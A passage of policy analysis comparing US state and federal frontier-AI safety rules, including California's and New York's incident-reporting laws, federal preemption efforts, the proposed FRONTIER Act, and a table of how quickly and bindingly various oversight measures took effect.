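The strictest American rules come from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to a state office, as GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits.

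The laws in California and New York are a fairly good example of a standard spreading without an agreement. GMF counts seven other states that introduced similar bills, and officials in California and New York have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident. A developer that writes a safety framework for California can use most of it in New York, so complying in each additional state takes less work.

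State laws are binding because courts can enforce them, and they cover the leading American developers, which do business in all three states. A foreign developer that offers its models there may also have to comply. But the California law has a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 needed, so capable models trained with fewer calculations can fall outside it.

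The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, much as a reluctant country tries to stop an international agreement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) says that none of these federal efforts has become a statute. They may still have influenced Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and xAI had sued but before any court had ruled.

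Congress could settle the conflict with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would cover developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The first version would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal law a minimum.

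The November elections improved the prospects for such a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, although the states may still move faster than Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump could therefore block a federal law too, unless enough Republicans voted to override him.

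### How quickly each measure arrived

| Measure | Binding? | Who checks? | Which developers does it reach? | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' guidance | No | Nobody | Any whose evaluators use it | 20 months from the network's launch |
| G7 reporting | No | Readers of the reports | Any that volunteer | 15 months from the code of conduct to the framework |
| ISO/IEC standard | Only if a law or contract requires it | Sometimes a certifier | Any that adopt it | About 3 years |
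| US early access | No | Federal agencies, mostly in private | Those that volunteer | 2 months from order to test framework |
| US testing agreements | No | A federal testing centre | Five American developers | In use since 2024 |
| White House accord | No | Auditors the companies hire | Six American companies | 3 months from signing to the auditor deadline |
| New York law | Yes | State officials and courts | Large developers active in the state | About a year from signing |
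| Illinois law | Yes | Auditors | Developers the state can regulate | Varies with the duty |

These delays can be roughly compared using the UN panel's figure that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown by about 20 to 40% in the two months between the June order and its framework, and at least sevenfold in the twenty months before the institutes finished their first guidance. Over three years of work on an ISO standard, it would have grown at least 35-fold, if the trend lasted that long.

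The quickest measures needed the fewest people to agree, so they are also easy to abandon. A company could leave the accord in a day, while repealing the New York law would take a vote of the legislature. Slower measures can stay useful despite the delay if they describe a method. Advice on how to keep testing a model until it shows its full ability will apply to next year's models, but a fixed list of test questions may already be too easy when it is published.

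The six companies are due to have auditors by 31 December, and New York's reporting duties begin the next day. If an auditor finds a serious incident that a company did not report, New York could fine the company. The accord gives the state no right to see the auditor's findings, so officials would see them only if the company published them, a whistleblower revealed them or a court ordered their release.
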